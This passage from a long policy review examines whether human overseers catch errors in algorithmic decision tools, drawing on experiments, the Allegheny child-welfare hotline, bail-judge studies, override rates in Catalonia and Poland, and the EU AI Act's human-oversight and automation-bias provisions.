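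The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This gap was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as most overseers do.

Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference on average. Explanations may have helped in some tasks and harmed in others, as the mazes and beer reviews suggest, but the average shows that adding them does not reliably help.

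What mattered much more was who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
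|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, the premise holds best where the algorithm is weaker than its overseer, which is also where agencies have the least reason to buy it. But the comparison is between different experiments, so other differences between the tasks may contribute.

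Experiments with generative AI show the same pattern as the earlier review. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from that review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The team checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, so extraction errors may remain.

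The new analysis is more favorable to explanations in one respect. People gained more from AI that gave them, a result the researchers call exploratory. This doesn't necessarily mean people detected more errors. If the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice will raise their score. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, which relies less on one checking the other.

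### What limits each aid in practice

Several of these aids only work if somebody already knows the right answers. An agency needs those answers to measure a system's accuracy, correct its confidence levels and select errors for training. The agency would have to repeat this work whenever the provider updates the model or the families it serves change. A correct overall accuracy figure can still mislead if the system is much less accurate for one group.

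Explanations and forced pauses can be used even when outcomes are unknown, but they take time. A caseworker with three minutes per file can't form her own view and then check the reasons behind the score. Pauses also stop working if people learn to type anything to get past them.

Outcome feedback is the hardest aid to supply. Suppose a caseworker handles 200 files a year, the score is wrong on 10% of them, and she learns the outcome of one file in five. She will hear about roughly four errors a year, perhaps long after she has forgotten the families.

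Those four would not be a fair sample either. If closing a file was a mistake, a later report may reveal it, but nobody reports that a family was fine. A bank likewise never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The decision can also change the outcome. If a high score is right and the caseworker acts on it, the help the family gets may keep the child safe, and the record will then look the same as if the score had been a false alarm.

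## Records of oversight in deployed systems

Hotline staff, judges and job-centre clerks use algorithms in decisions that change people's lives. Their employers' records show what overseers do after months or years with the same system, when mistakes harm real people. But the records seldom show what the right answer was. The strongest evidence that overseers can tell when an algorithm is wrong comes from a case where a software fault happened to reveal the right answer.

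### A child-welfare hotline that showed wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County began showing the staff of its child-welfare hotline a risk score for most calls. One statistical model estimated how likely each child was to be living away from home later, and another estimated how likely it was that someone would call about the child again. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the score for living away from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a call worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval.

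Some of the scores were wrong because the tool's queries to the county's databases sometimes returned zero when a family did have records. A family with a long history could therefore look like one with none. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used it to test whether staff overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one shown on the screen. In most cases the two scores were equal or close.

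Staff did use the scores. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, but not the same kinds of call. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not follow the scores blindly, though:

| What staff saw | What they should have seen | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | almost 60% |
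| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | about 30% |
| Mandatory label | All labelled cases, right or wrong | 66% |
| Mandatory label | No label | 57% |

Scores that were too low had surprisingly little effect on staff decisions. Families who should have had the label were about as likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

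Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated families with these scores much like families with correct ones. They also investigated 57% of the families labelled by mistake, only nine percentage points below the rate for all labelled families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of Maryland courts, where clerical mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Overseers in both places caught errors in one direction better than in the other, but the direction differed.

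The hotline staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which held hundreds of items and often the correct value where the tool had used a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job with a score on the screen would do as well.

### What the hotline staff noticed

The study shows that people can protect families from an algorithm's errors. It is less clear whether they did so by comparing their own judgement with the algorithm's. A call worker who decided from the file and ignored the score would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. The change in decisions after the launch suggests that staff did not ignore the scores altogether, but nobody recorded what staff thought before they saw the scores.

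The recalculated scores are also imperfect because the researchers computed them after some of the records had changed, for instance because the county now named a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation adds damaging information to a family's file, the original score may look too low partly because staff investigated the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

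This study also measures errors only against the score the model would have given with the right data. That score could itself be wrong about a family, and staff would find such an error harder to spot than a missing history.

Staff corrected many single errors, but they do not seem to have discovered the systematic error that caused them, which came to light only some time after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected it if the tool had displayed the data it used, although staff might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific output. By that definition, oversight at the hotline worked fairly well for months, even though the queries kept returning zeros.

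### Outcomes that nobody sees

Without a fault of this kind, researchers have to judge overrides by what happened afterwards, which they can see in only some cases.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial. The algorithm would also have released 80, but she frees ten people it would have detained and detains ten it would have freed. Three of the ten she freed then miss court or get arrested again. Her overrides helped if more than three of the ten she detained would have done the same, and did harm if fewer than three would have. The court's records don't show how many would have, because those ten people were in jail.

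The *selective-labels problem* arises when the decision under study determines which outcomes can be observed. It affects the hotline study's figures on opened cases, which cover only the families that staff chose to investigate. The study's main comparison avoids the problem because the researchers could recalculate a score for every family, investigated or not.

### Bail judges against their algorithm

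Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided the problem for bail decisions. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored defendants with a simple points system, based mainly on age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16% and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

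A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter than its designers, even if she doesn't think it has misjudged anyone. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how often the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again before their case ended. They call either event misconduct.

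To estimate this, the researchers needed to know what the detained defendants would have done. Cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so judges who worked similar shifts got similar defendants by chance. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, and for the most lenient, nearly all outcomes are known. They plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone. They then did the same for the defendants below each risk-score cut-off to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at different release rates.

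Without the random assignment, the researchers could only have made extreme assumptions about the detained defendants. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if none of those defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and zero if all of them would have.

With it, they estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (with a standard error of 6 points). On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though this figure is less certain (with a standard error of 14 points). Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimate for all defendants, including those in jail, is 14.7%. If judges had detained the riskiest people, the rate among released defendants should be clearly lower than the rate for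 all defendants.

The study is most open to criticism for its extrapolation. Angelova and colleagues also tried a version that extends the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumes the extreme possible outcomes for the few remaining defendants. In that version, at least 87% of judges still performed worse than the algorithm. Counting only new arrests, or only missed court dates, gave similar results. The judges might also have pursued other goals, although the law in that city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same main result.

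These findings are compatible with those from the hotline because the hotline staff did well against scores computed from faulty data, whereas the judges did badly against an algorithm that was working as intended. Nobody has shown that the hotline staff would have done better than correctly computed scores. The judges also had less information. They usually decided before the hearing, from a report that listed the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts, and the hearing itself lasted less than five minutes.

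### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges made better decisions than the algorithm would have. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so this was not just luck. The estimates are too imprecise to classify individual judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared everyone else with a group that very probably did worse than the algorithm.

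The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Neither years of experience nor a law degree distinguished the groups. Past work as a police officer was the only background characteristic with a statistically significant effect, making someone about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicts misconduct. They were also more willing to release people for whom court officers had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors do predict misconduct. They more often required money for release, while the better judges more often required supervision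 or addiction treatment. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, drug use and money problems.

The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change detectably.

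Private information can therefore make an overseer more accurate than an algorithm, as the theory predicts, but most of these judges had such information and used it badly. The evidence on why they did so is only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned judges to use or ignore particular facts. The finding would also be hard for a court to act on, because letting only the good judges override the algorithm would require knowing who they are, and more than three years of records were not enough to identify them with confidence.

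### Override rates

Agencies rarely have studies like these. What they can usually count is how often staff depart from the advice.

| System | Share of advice overridden | Evidence on whether the overrides were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, mandatory labels | 34% | Staff overrode wrong labels more often (43%) |
| Bail algorithm | 18% | Most judges did worse than the algorithm |
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | 5% or less, according to an official | No comparison of overrides with outcomes |
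| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | under 4% | No valid standard of a right answer |

It is tempting to read the low rates as proof that staff rubber-stamp the output. But 3% may be exactly right if 3% of the advice is wrong and those are the cases that staff override. Two offices that each handle 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, with 30 pieces of wrong advice, could have the same override rate and very different results:

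| Per 1,000 decisions | Office that overrides only errors | Office that overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 1 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 29 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 0 | 58 |

Without any overseer there would have been 30 wrong decisions, so the second office makes things worse.

An override rate becomes more informative once someone knows how often the advice is wrong. Staff cannot correct more errors than they make overrides, so:

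share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If 20% of the advice is wrong, staff who override 3% of all advice catch at most 15% of the errors.

RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or become violent. Staff enter their assessments, the program calculates a risk level, and about a hundred "validators" check whether the level fits the data. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports a senior official's estimate that the validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* quotes government sources who put the tool's success rate at 75% to 80%. If that means that 20% to 25% of its ratings are wrong, the validators, who disagree with at most 5% of ratings, can correct at most a quarter of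 the errors.

Both figures are officials' statements rather than a published count, and it's unclear what "success" means. A medium-risk rating isn't a mistake just because the prisoner does not reoffend. According to a 2014 official report, the tool gave a medium or high rating to 77% of those who reoffended and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending had not come true. To correct these ratings, a validator would have needed to know which of the many flagged prisoners would not reoffend.

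The selective-labels problem also affects these accuracy figures. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, notes that the only detailed recidivism study covered 410 prisoners who got temporary release in 2010, 12% of the study's full sample. The authorities had presumably picked them because they seemed safe, so RisCanvi might be more or less accurate for other prisoners. Euronews (2024), citing the foundation's audit, reports that by 2022 RisCanvi directly affected the cases of about 7,713 people.

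### Why clerks in Poland rarely said no

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. An algorithm proposed a profile based on a questionnaire, and a clerk could change it. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that clerks did so in fewer than 4% of cases.

Despite the low rate, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The profiles' accuracy was also in doubt. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. The ministry had decided what share of people should end up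 in each profile and adjusted the formula until it produced roughly those shares. The algorithm had never measured a person's needs, so a clerk who compared its result with her own view of those needs was comparing two different things.

Overriding also took more effort than agreeing, because only clerks who changed a profile had to justify their choice. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reported in 2018 that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Some clerks got round this by entering answers that would produce the profile they wanted. Official statistics would count these cases as agreement, so the true rate of disagreement was higher than 4% by an unknown amount.

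*How context matters*, a 2025 article on the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's mental limits and neglected their working conditions. It sorts these conditions into policy, organisational, professional and technological ones. A clerk may see that a profile is wrong and accept it anyway because changing it means paperwork. The premise covers only whether the clerk can see the error.

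### Pressure and blame

American records show that such conditions can strongly affect the override rate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced re-election. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. An observer who saw only the override rate might have concluded that the judges had developed automation bias before the election and lost it afterwards.

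The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which judges got an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, only the advice attached to the algorithm's risk predictions had changed, not the predictions themselves. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation gives judges cover. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed the advice, which gives her a reason to follow it whether or not she believes it.

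The most worrying record concerns a tool that advises American immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017 it stopped recommending release. Because it now recommended detention even for people it would previously have recommended releasing, officers who compared each recommendation with their own judgement should have disagreed far more often. But according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

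This change affected the advice in all cases, so it should have been the easiest kind to notice by comparing many of them. The officers may well have noticed it and followed the new advice anyway, perhaps because they took it as an instruction from above or knew that a supervisor would reverse them. The records contain only their final decisions, not what they would have decided without the tool, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Researchers could investigate this in an experiment by asking people for their own judgement first and giving the same case to others with different advice, though they would find it much harder to reproduce the supervisor's influence.

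## Legal analysis and proposals for changing the oversight duty

The immigration officers may have followed the changed tool because they thought their employer wanted them to. If so, training them to spot errors would not have helped, because the problem lay with whoever changed the tool. Similarly, Green argues that oversight rules in general fail to protect people, make faulty systems look acceptable, and shift the blame for those systems to junior staff.

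### How oversight rules can shield a faulty system

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, when passing sentence. The court worried that the score might be wrong or biased, so it required a list of known concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It also said the score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one anyway.

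Green thinks this reasoning contradicts itself, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that is the influence that worried the court. In his view, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to show to judges at all.

Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial-recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed the investigation, not the technology, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

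Some regulators have warned that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions count as fully automated. An agency could meet that standard by having its staff disagree more often, whether or not they do so in the right cases. Green argues that an algorithm that needs many overrides should instead be repaired or withdrawn.

These examples show that officials use human oversight to defend their systems, but not how often an agency would have rejected a system without that defence. The Wisconsin court might have allowed COMPAS even without it.

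### Green's institutional alternative

Green wants neither to ban algorithms nor to let them run unsupervised. He would require an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it:

1. The agency rules out uses that would be unjust however accurate the algorithm is. Green puts facial recognition by the police in this group.
2. It assesses how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can largely decide alone where little discretion is needed. People should decide without an untrustworthy one where much discretion is needed. In the mixed cases, people decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.
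3. It tests people and the algorithm together, first with lay people, because such experiments are quick, and then with the practitioners who would use the tool.
4. It plans how to monitor the tool in use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
5. It publishes its justification and waits for approval by the public or an elected body. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

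In 2022 Green knew of no policy that required the third step. Under that step, an algorithm must improve people's decisions, and people must be able to oversee it. The risk scores in Green and Chen's experiments met the first requirement but not the second.

The proposal would have people who can run experiments and collect data judge whether a tool works, rather than the caseworker, who sees one file at a time. But a city council can still approve a bad tool, especially if the agency that wants it also designs the tests. Tests on lay people may also give misleading results, since civil servants and experienced radiologists sometimes responded to advice quite differently from others.

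### The automation-bias clause

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the clause that overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the legislative history does not explain why lawmakers named only this one.

Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, including workload, training and the working environment. A provider can design a caseworker's screen and put a warning in the manual, but it can't reduce her workload. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 14 together with the deployer's duty under Article 26 to appoint competent and supported overseers. They conclude that deployers must also make overseers aware of the bias, as far as they control its causes. This interpretation is plausible, but Article 26 does not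 mention automation bias.

The duty is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument that a provider has done enough once the manual contains a warning, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider cannot claim that without checking whether its warnings work. A regulator could then cite automation bias itself as evidence of a breach, but would have to prove that the bias had occurred.

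One bad decision will rarely prove automation bias. If a caseworker closes a file after seeing a score that is too low, she may have deferred to the score, or she may have read the file and made the same mistake independently. Psychologists usually demonstrate the bias with experiments, which would be slow and expensive to run for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and how long they spent on each case. Approval of a thick file in ten seconds would be strong evidence that nobody checked it, though a twenty-minute review with the same result would prove little either way.

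It may also be unclear whether the advice was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example of a recruitment tool whose provider promises that it will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. But the employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such thresholds. It is therefore unclear whether an overseer who accepts the list is over-relying on the tool.

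The clause could even encourage under-reliance. Because it mentions only over-reliance, a provider can reduce its legal risk by designing the system so that overseers object more often. The deployer and the people affected would be harmed when overseers rejected good advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise an exemption in Article 6(3). A provider may decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then doesn't apply. The exemption depends on human review being effective, which is in doubt.

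They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the duty changes as the evidence does. The standards could then require measures that reduce the bias by means other than raising awareness of it, such as a lighter workload. But the research often conflicts. A provider that wanted to add explanations could cite the maze experiments in support, while a critic could cite the beer-review study against them.

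### Human review and data protection law

Wilson, Swana and colleagues warn in *Humanwashing* (2026) that adding a human to the process can take a decision outside the General Data Protection Regulation's rules on solely automated decisions, even if little is known about what the human does.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice issued a judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. As Laux and Ruschemeier read it, a score can itself count as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it, even if an employee has the power to decide otherwise. An agency could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. The judgment also lets courts ask how much the score determined the outcome, which is a more practical question than whether the employee was aware of her bias.

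### Conditions for effective oversight

If Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, "effective" needs a definition. Sterz and colleagues give four conditions that an overseer must meet. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists five preconditions, three for monitoring a system and two for intervening. The table applies them to the caseworker.

| Condition | What it means for the caseworker | Does it concern detection? |
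|---|---|---|
| **Sterz and colleagues** | | |
| Causal power | Her decision to close a high-scoring file takes effect | No |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a wrong score and what to do about it | Yes |
| Self-control | She is alert and free to act on her decision | Indirectly, through attention |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent harm | Indirectly, through effort |
| **Gaube and colleagues** | | |
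| Information availability | Evidence of the error reaches her in time | Yes |
| Information detection | She notices the evidence | Yes |
| Information interpretation | She understands what it implies about the score | Yes |
| Oversight capability | She has the authority, skill and willingness to act | No |
| Intervention feasibility | A suitable action is available at a bearable cost | No |

Article 14 covers an overseer's power to intervene fairly well and their knowledge in more general terms, but Sterz and colleagues find almost nothing in it about their intentions. They give the example of a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, two aims that may conflict. They also warn that an overseer who must write a report after every override may stop overriding. The Polish job centres had a rule of this kind.

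The three monitoring preconditions help identify where monitoring failed. People in the dot-guessing experiment could see the gap between their guess and the advice, but most did not work out what it meant, so the problem was probably interpretation. When a caseworker's file contains no trace of an error, the problem is availability, and warning the caseworker to pay attention won't solve it.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, a system designer might monitor the tool's performance over many patients, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules. This division suits systematic errors, which the radiologist has little chance of seeing. They tried their template for describing such arrangements on four cases, from recruitment to insulin delivery, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities. They did not measure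 whether it helped overseers catch more errors.

People in different layers of oversight also need to communicate. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that oversight depends on relationships among professionals, and between them and the tool's developers and the people it affects. Banks worries that confident-looking output will discourage professionals from consulting one another. If hotline staff in Allegheny County had compared their odd cases and taken them to the tool's developers, they might have found the database fault sooner. Banks bases her argument on the sociology of expertise, and whether these relationships help people detect errors has yet to be tested.

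### What oversight can do without detecting errors

A defender of Article 14 can accept most of the experimental evidence and still want a human in charge, because people affected by a decision may need someone who can listen to them and change it. If a mother tells the caseworker that the police report in her file concerns another family, the caseworker can correct the error without having to find it. But this works only if the mother knows what the file contains and has a reason to object. When the agency wrongly closes a child's case, nobody is likely to complain on the child's behalf.

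The power to stop a system is also useful when someone else finds the fault. Once an engineer reports that the database is returning false zeros, the agency needs someone with the authority to switch off the score.

Accountability is a weaker defence. Under the definition Sterz and colleagues use, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she has causal power, self-control and sufficient knowledge of the situation. By that definition, the caseworker isn't responsible for missing a wrong score she can't recognise. Holding her accountable anyway would be the scapegoating that Green describes.

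Defenders can also point out that human oversight is one of several safeguards the Act requires, along with risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy and robustness. These other requirements should reduce the number of errors that reach the overseer. However, Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain. Testing tends to remove the frequent and obvious faults, so the remaining errors will probably be rarer and harder to see, and people are worst at catching errors of that kind.

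Whether an imperfect check is better than none depends on what the agency would do without it. If the agency would otherwise act on every score automatically, the overseer helps if she prevents more harm by correcting wrong advice than she causes by rejecting right advice. Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm in a similar comparison.

But if the agency may use the score only because a human reviews it, there would be no score without the overseer, and the fair comparison is with caseworkers who decide unaided. The overseer looks better by that comparison, because people with AI advice usually did better than people alone in the pooled experiments. Green would still object where the use itself is unjust, because a more effective overseer would make it harder to argue against the system. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before it is clear what makes it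 effective.

Some designs leave the overseer less to do. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that offer a short list of answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has only one entry, the system decides alone. Otherwise a person picks from the list, which made decisions more accurate on some tasks.

### Checklists and performance tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been told about over-reliance and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. In a performance test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed its errors and overrode the outputs that needed overriding.

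A checklist is easy to complete, but an agency could tick every box even if its caseworkers never caught a wrong score. Performance tests measure what the law is supposed to achieve, but they require expertise, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and may need repeating when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. An agency with perfect paperwork but ineffective oversight would then go untested, so it would be safer to decide whether to test based on how much harm an undetected error could do.

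A useful test has to mix known errors with correct advice, or an overseer who objects to everything will get a perfect score. It also needs many errors. If a caseworker catches six out of ten, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. If an office catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. At a realistic rate of one error in 50 files, a test with 100 errors needs 5,000 files. Fifty caseworkers could share them, with 100 files and two errors each. That would measure the office's hit rate, but two errors are too few to tell much about any one caseworker.

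Before launch, an agency could test staff on old files with deliberately altered scores. During use, it could slip such files into the normal workload and withdraw them before anyone acted on them. Repeated tests would also show whether staff were losing their skills, a risk that Gaube and colleagues raise because people who rely on AI get less practice. But the tests would cover only the kinds of error that somebody had thought of, and the designers of the Allegheny tool had presumably not expected the false zeros.

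Technical standards are the obvious place for such requirements. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. But Sterz and colleagues point out that a court can still find the company's oversight ineffective, so a standard that is just a simple checklist might not protect it.

Langer and colleagues reported that in 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working on a trustworthiness framework, and that an international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was in draft. The Commission's guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 could also settle whether "effective" oversight requires evidence of performance. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable criteria, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always justify its choice afterwards.

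### Audits and outcome feedback

A statistical audit is better suited to finding systematic errors than a test of individual overseers, but it needs many cases. In the recruitment example, the tool picked three of ten women and four of ten men, so picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An auditor would need about 180 candidates of each sex for that gap of 30% to 40% to reach two standard errors.

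An audit can also examine the overseers, and Green proposes checking their overrides for racial disparities. Such an audit is still subject to the selective-labels problem, because nobody learns the outcomes for some families. To reduce this problem, an agency could have a second team assess a random sample of files without seeing the scores. The team's judgements could be wrong, but they would cover some of those families.

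The feedback that Biermann, Horton and Walter found missing from Article 14 would fit better in Article 26, because the deployer is more likely than the provider to learn what happened after a decision. The form of the feedback matters, because people made worse forecasts about defendants after seeing individual outcomes. A caseworker might learn more from a summary of what happened to 100 families with similar scores than from the outcome of her last case, though the summary would still leave out families whose outcomes are unknown.

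### Requiring two people to agree

Under Article 14(5), two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" a biometric match, such as a face on a camera matched to a database.

Suppose each person would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. One person alone would let through 300 out of 1,000. Two people would let through 90 if their errors are independent, 180 if the second person repeats 60% of the first person's errors, and 300 if they always make the same mistakes. The rule also blocks more correct matches, because either person can reject one. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches independently, together they block 19%.

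Two people are likely to make the same error when they compare the same blurred image with the same lookalike and know the system has declared a match. In the picture-recognition experiments, people's mistakes overlapped more with other people's than with machines'. The second person may also be less careful if she knows a colleague has already confirmed the match. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to recruitment, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. "Separately" should therefore mean that neither knows the other's answer, but Article 14(5) does not specify this. It would help more if the second person checked different evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time.

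EU or national law can set the rule aside as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A case like the one in Detroit could fall within this exception.

Lawmakers could extend the two-person rule in Article 14(5) to other high-risk systems, but they would have to decide which decisions need a second person. Article 14(5) requires one when the first person agrees with the system. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a call worker needed a supervisor's approval only to depart from the mandatory label. This guards against a call worker dismissing a correct warning, but not against one following a wrong score.
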